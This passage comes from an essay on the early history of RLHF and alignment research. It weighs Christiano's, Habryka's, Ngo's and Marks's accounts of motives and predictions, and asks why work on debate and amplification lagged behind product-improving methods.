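Christiano is most credible about what he planned and what went wrong. He reported a failed prototype, a badly missed schedule and a large mistake about how capable models would need to be, none of which helps his case. He is much less reliable about how AI would have developed without him, and he described his own figures as wild guesses. Even what he predicted earlier is in dispute. Habryka, who warned that he might be misremembering, recalls Christiano thinking it quite unlikely that RLHF would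 have as large an effect as it had with ChatGPT, because otherwise commercial researchers would already be working on it. Christiano said his position was that somebody would certainly do RLHF, and that doing it early would let researchers start on the next problem.

The critics' inferences about motives also need checking. Ngo originally took Amodei's leadership of OpenAI's paper on how language models improve with size as proof that Amodei wouldn't hold back even research that obviously sped up AI. He retracted this when readers told him that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months and that Amodei had reportedly opposed its publication. A passage about GPT-2 in Sebastian Mallaby's book lists Christiano among those who favored aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported it.

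The dispute complicates the idea that researchers were slow to take up prosaic alignment. They adopted the part that improved products within a few years, while the part meant to help people judge what they couldn't understand lagged. Christiano says this was because the models were too weak, while Ngo says people found reasons to do work that brought them prestige and influence. If weak models were the only obstacle, research on debate and amplification should have flourished once models became 100 times larger. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this research has flourished. Marks says he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his team's work involves Anthropic's private training methods and some makes the company's models more valuable.
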